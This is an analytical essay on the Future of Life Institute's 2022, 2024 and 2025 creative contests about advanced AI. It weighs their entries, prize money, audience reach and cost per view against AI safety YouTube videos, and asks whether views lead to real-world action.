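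Another reader had been hoping that someone would make a more realistic *Universal Paperclips*, but wrote after about a minute of play that "I would be initially somewhat confused about what's going on". The reader pointed out that players of the older game at least know from the start that they are supposed to make paperclips. There was also a complaint that the text appears too slowly for fast readers. Shapiro thanked them for the feedback.

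Shapiro made the game for newcomers, and most LessWrong readers aren't newcomers, so their enjoyment is poor evidence that his intended players would like it or learn from it. The confusion is a little more informative, because a newcomer would probably find the opening at least as hard as someone who wanted a game like this. But this was one person's first minute, and they said they hadn't played enough to judge the whole game.

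*Project Basilisk* (2026), a similar game that was not a contest entry, gives some sense of how widely a game like Shapiro's might be played. In both games, the player builds an AI lab and races rivals to AGI. A developer called motion-cactus posted *Project Basilisk* on a browser games site in March, and by about April people had played it 1,901 times for a total of 1,658 hours, or 52 minutes per play. One player wrote that it had got them to "really look into the current state of AI", which is the sort of effect FLI was hoping for. Shapiro's game may have done much better or worse.

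### The 2022 and 2024 contests

FLI had already run two large creative contests about advanced AI, and more is known about what became of the winners.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Audience figure for a winning work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding (2022) | 144 teams | Advertised as $100,000 or more; listed prizes total at most $70,000 | None |
| Superintelligence Imagined (2024) | More than 180 | $70,000 | About 500,000 views of *Writing Doom* by September 2025 |
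| Keep the Future Human (2025) | More than 300 | Over $100,000 | None |

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered prizes for works based on an essay that says nobody should build AGI under present conditions. Its 2022 contest had asked for hopeful futures that included AGI. According to FLI's announcement on the EA Forum, entries had to be set in 2045, in a world where AGI had existed for at least five years and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Teams had to explain how their world had got there. They wrote a timeline with events for each year from 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's life, and answers to questions such as how AGI had stayed under control. They also made a picture, video or piece of music.

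Some EA Forum readers objected that the rules ruled out any plausible entry. They expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years, after which the familiar balance between the United States, the EU and China would not last. Another reader compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The reader argued that writers would imagine a milder virus and better masks, and anyone who planned from their stories would prepare for the wrong pandemic. One person responsible for the rules replied that rapid change after AGI was not guaranteed, and that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting".

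The COVID comparison is a good objection if the aim was to find policies, which was one of FLI's four goals in 2022. It matters less for the other three, because getting people to think more positively about the future, finding collaborators and improving FLI's own messaging don't depend on how likely a given world is.

Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, reported "hundreds of applications" to the 2022 contest, while the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. Jones may have been counting loosely, or counting people. The figure of 144 is better for comparison with the roughly 300 submissions in 2025 because it is a count of entries.

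FLI advertised "$100,000 plus" in prizes in the *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) and "up to $100,000" on its project page. But the prizes listed in the EA Forum announcement total $60,000, plus up to five discretionary prizes of up to $2,000 each, which leaves at least $30,000 unexplained.

In 2024, FLI ran *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest for works explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. FLI originally planned five prizes of $10,000. According to its contest page, it added a $20,000 grand prize because it was so impressed by the nine judges' favourite, Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*. In the film, the writers of a television series have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and a new colleague with a PhD in machine learning helps them work out how it would behave. Seven other works received honourable mentions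 but no money.

*Writing Doom* had about 500,000 views by September 2025, according to *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025), an EA Forum post by someone who makes such videos. It is the only clear popular success known to have come out of these contests. At 27 minutes, it would have exceeded the 20-minute limit that FLI set in 2025. FLI had some reason for the limit, because judges in 2024 had complained that a 34-minute film and an 80-minute animation lost their attention. But viewers will evidently watch a longer film if it is good enough, and a limit excludes good long films as well as bad ones.

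The success of one film out of more than 180 entries is weak evidence of what an ordinary winner can expect. It is also unclear how many of its views *Writing Doom* would have had without the prize. The evidence that the contest changed what got made is better for another winner, a video interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its maker, who runs the YouTube channel Dr Waku, told FLI that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition.

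### What attention costs

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has a professional video team, reported that its documentary-style video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* had passed 10 million views by early 2026 and that the team's next video had passed 3 million. The first video's count is at least twenty times that of *Writing Doom*, though the two counts were taken some months apart.

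80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on its video, including about $75,000 of staff time, according to *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025). That is a little over one cent per view, though the figure may leave out later spending on promotion. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* estimates that *Writing Doom* cost at most $20,000, which would be up to four cents per view.

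FLI spent roughly as much on prizes for 24 works in 2025 as 80,000 Hours spent on one video. To match that video's views per dollar, the 24 winners would together need about eight million views. One of the winners is a board game that people have to print out, so it is unlikely to contribute many of them.

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a standard measure that donors could use to compare AI safety channels on YouTube. They chose the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar:

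views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

They took views and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watch 33% of a video, unless the creator supplied better data. They counted unpaid work as a cost, at the rate the creator suggested, and subtracted any advertising and sponsorship income. The audience score starts at 1 for an average person and rises with influence. An audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The message score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the person using the formula agrees with the video.

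They found that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about eight ordinary minutes per dollar, and paying people the global average wage to watch would buy ten. Neither of the last two figures includes the cost of making the video.

The estimates are uncertain. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* replied that Abramovitch and Chen had badly undercounted the audience for its author's short clips and overstated their cost, and that correcting both would raise his score from 18 to 389. It also pointed out that the 17 million views they had credited to FLI's podcast belonged to FLI's whole YouTube channel, and put the podcast's own total at about one million. Abramovitch agreed that he had used the whole channel and that the figure had a wide margin of error, but he stood by his costs, arguing that creators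 who work unpaid at first will eventually need a salary. The scores for audience and message are matters of judgement, and he and Chen invited readers to substitute their own.

Viewing time per dollar is a simpler measure that doesn't depend on the quality scores. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a proposal to train and pay new video makers, puts it at about 120 minutes for AI safety video. Mox was promoting its own programme, so the estimate may be generous. At that rate, a $10,000 grand prize would have to produce 20,000 hours of attention to match spending on video. *Project Basilisk* had managed about a twelfth of that. An hour of playing may well teach people more than an hour of watching, but it would have to be worth about twelve times as much to make up the difference.

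The comparison understates the cost of contests, because prize money is only part of it. About 300 individuals or teams entered in 2025, and most earned nothing. If each entry took 40 hours of work at $20 an hour, entrants contributed $240,000 of labour, more than twice the grand and runner-up prizes combined. Abramovitch and Chen would count that time as a cost, although it was free to FLI.

### Why views don't show changed minds

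A view shows only that somebody started a video, not whether they finished it, believed it, or already agreed with it. The same people tend to subscribe to several AI safety channels, according to *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, so adding up views across videos counts many of them more than once.

Minutes watched are a better measure than views, but not all minutes are equally valuable. Michael Dickens, whom the same post cites, suspects that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answers that hardly anyone acts because of a one-minute clip, but that people do act after a long video or a book. Both could be right, since a short work can introduce somebody to an idea and a longer one can persuade them to act on it.

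The clearest evidence that more views don't always lead to more action comes from emails to politicians. On 30 May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could write to their representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI made with the larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to the post, which cites conversations with both organisations. The author attributes the difference to Siliconversations spending the whole video asking people to send an email, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link underneath.

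FLI aimed to prompt real-world action. Sixsmith and Stadhouder's animation covers what viewers can do, so it could have prompted more action than a more popular game, and the game's play count would not show this. An email to a representative is still a modest outcome, since the representative may ignore it.

80,000 Hours had a similar problem with a far larger audience. When it released its third video, the team said it could have made the next steps clearer in the past and had built a web page to help viewers find them. One reader found the third video too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

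Some effects also take years to appear, so counts taken in the first year won't include them. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. A teenager who played one of the winning games in 2025 could end up drafting AI regulations in 2035.

### What FLI did with the winners afterwards

FLI publicised the winners of its earlier contests. In the year after the worldbuilding contest, it produced a podcast series about the eight winning worlds and the teams behind them. One episode, *Imagine: What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, has 78 plays on the hosting site Zencastr, though it was probably available elsewhere too. FLI also partnered with Hollywood, Health and Society, a group that works with screenwriters, on a contest for television pilots set in a good future. After the 2024 contest, FLI interviewed Shepherd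 on its podcast in *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024). At the end of the year, the Future of Life Institute (2024) listed the contest among its "greatest hits".

Nothing comparable is apparent for the 2025 winners. The Future of Life Institute's one-line summaries of its newsletters up to autumn 2026 mention the contest only in December 2025. The 2026 summaries include a campaign called Protect What's Human and a Washington gathering called the Pro-Human Assembly, both of which could have used a short animation or a game. Each summary covers only a few items, so FLI may have shown the works at an event or linked to them in an issue without mentioning them in the summary. A second round would be harder to miss, and there is no sign of one, or of a published evaluation of the first.
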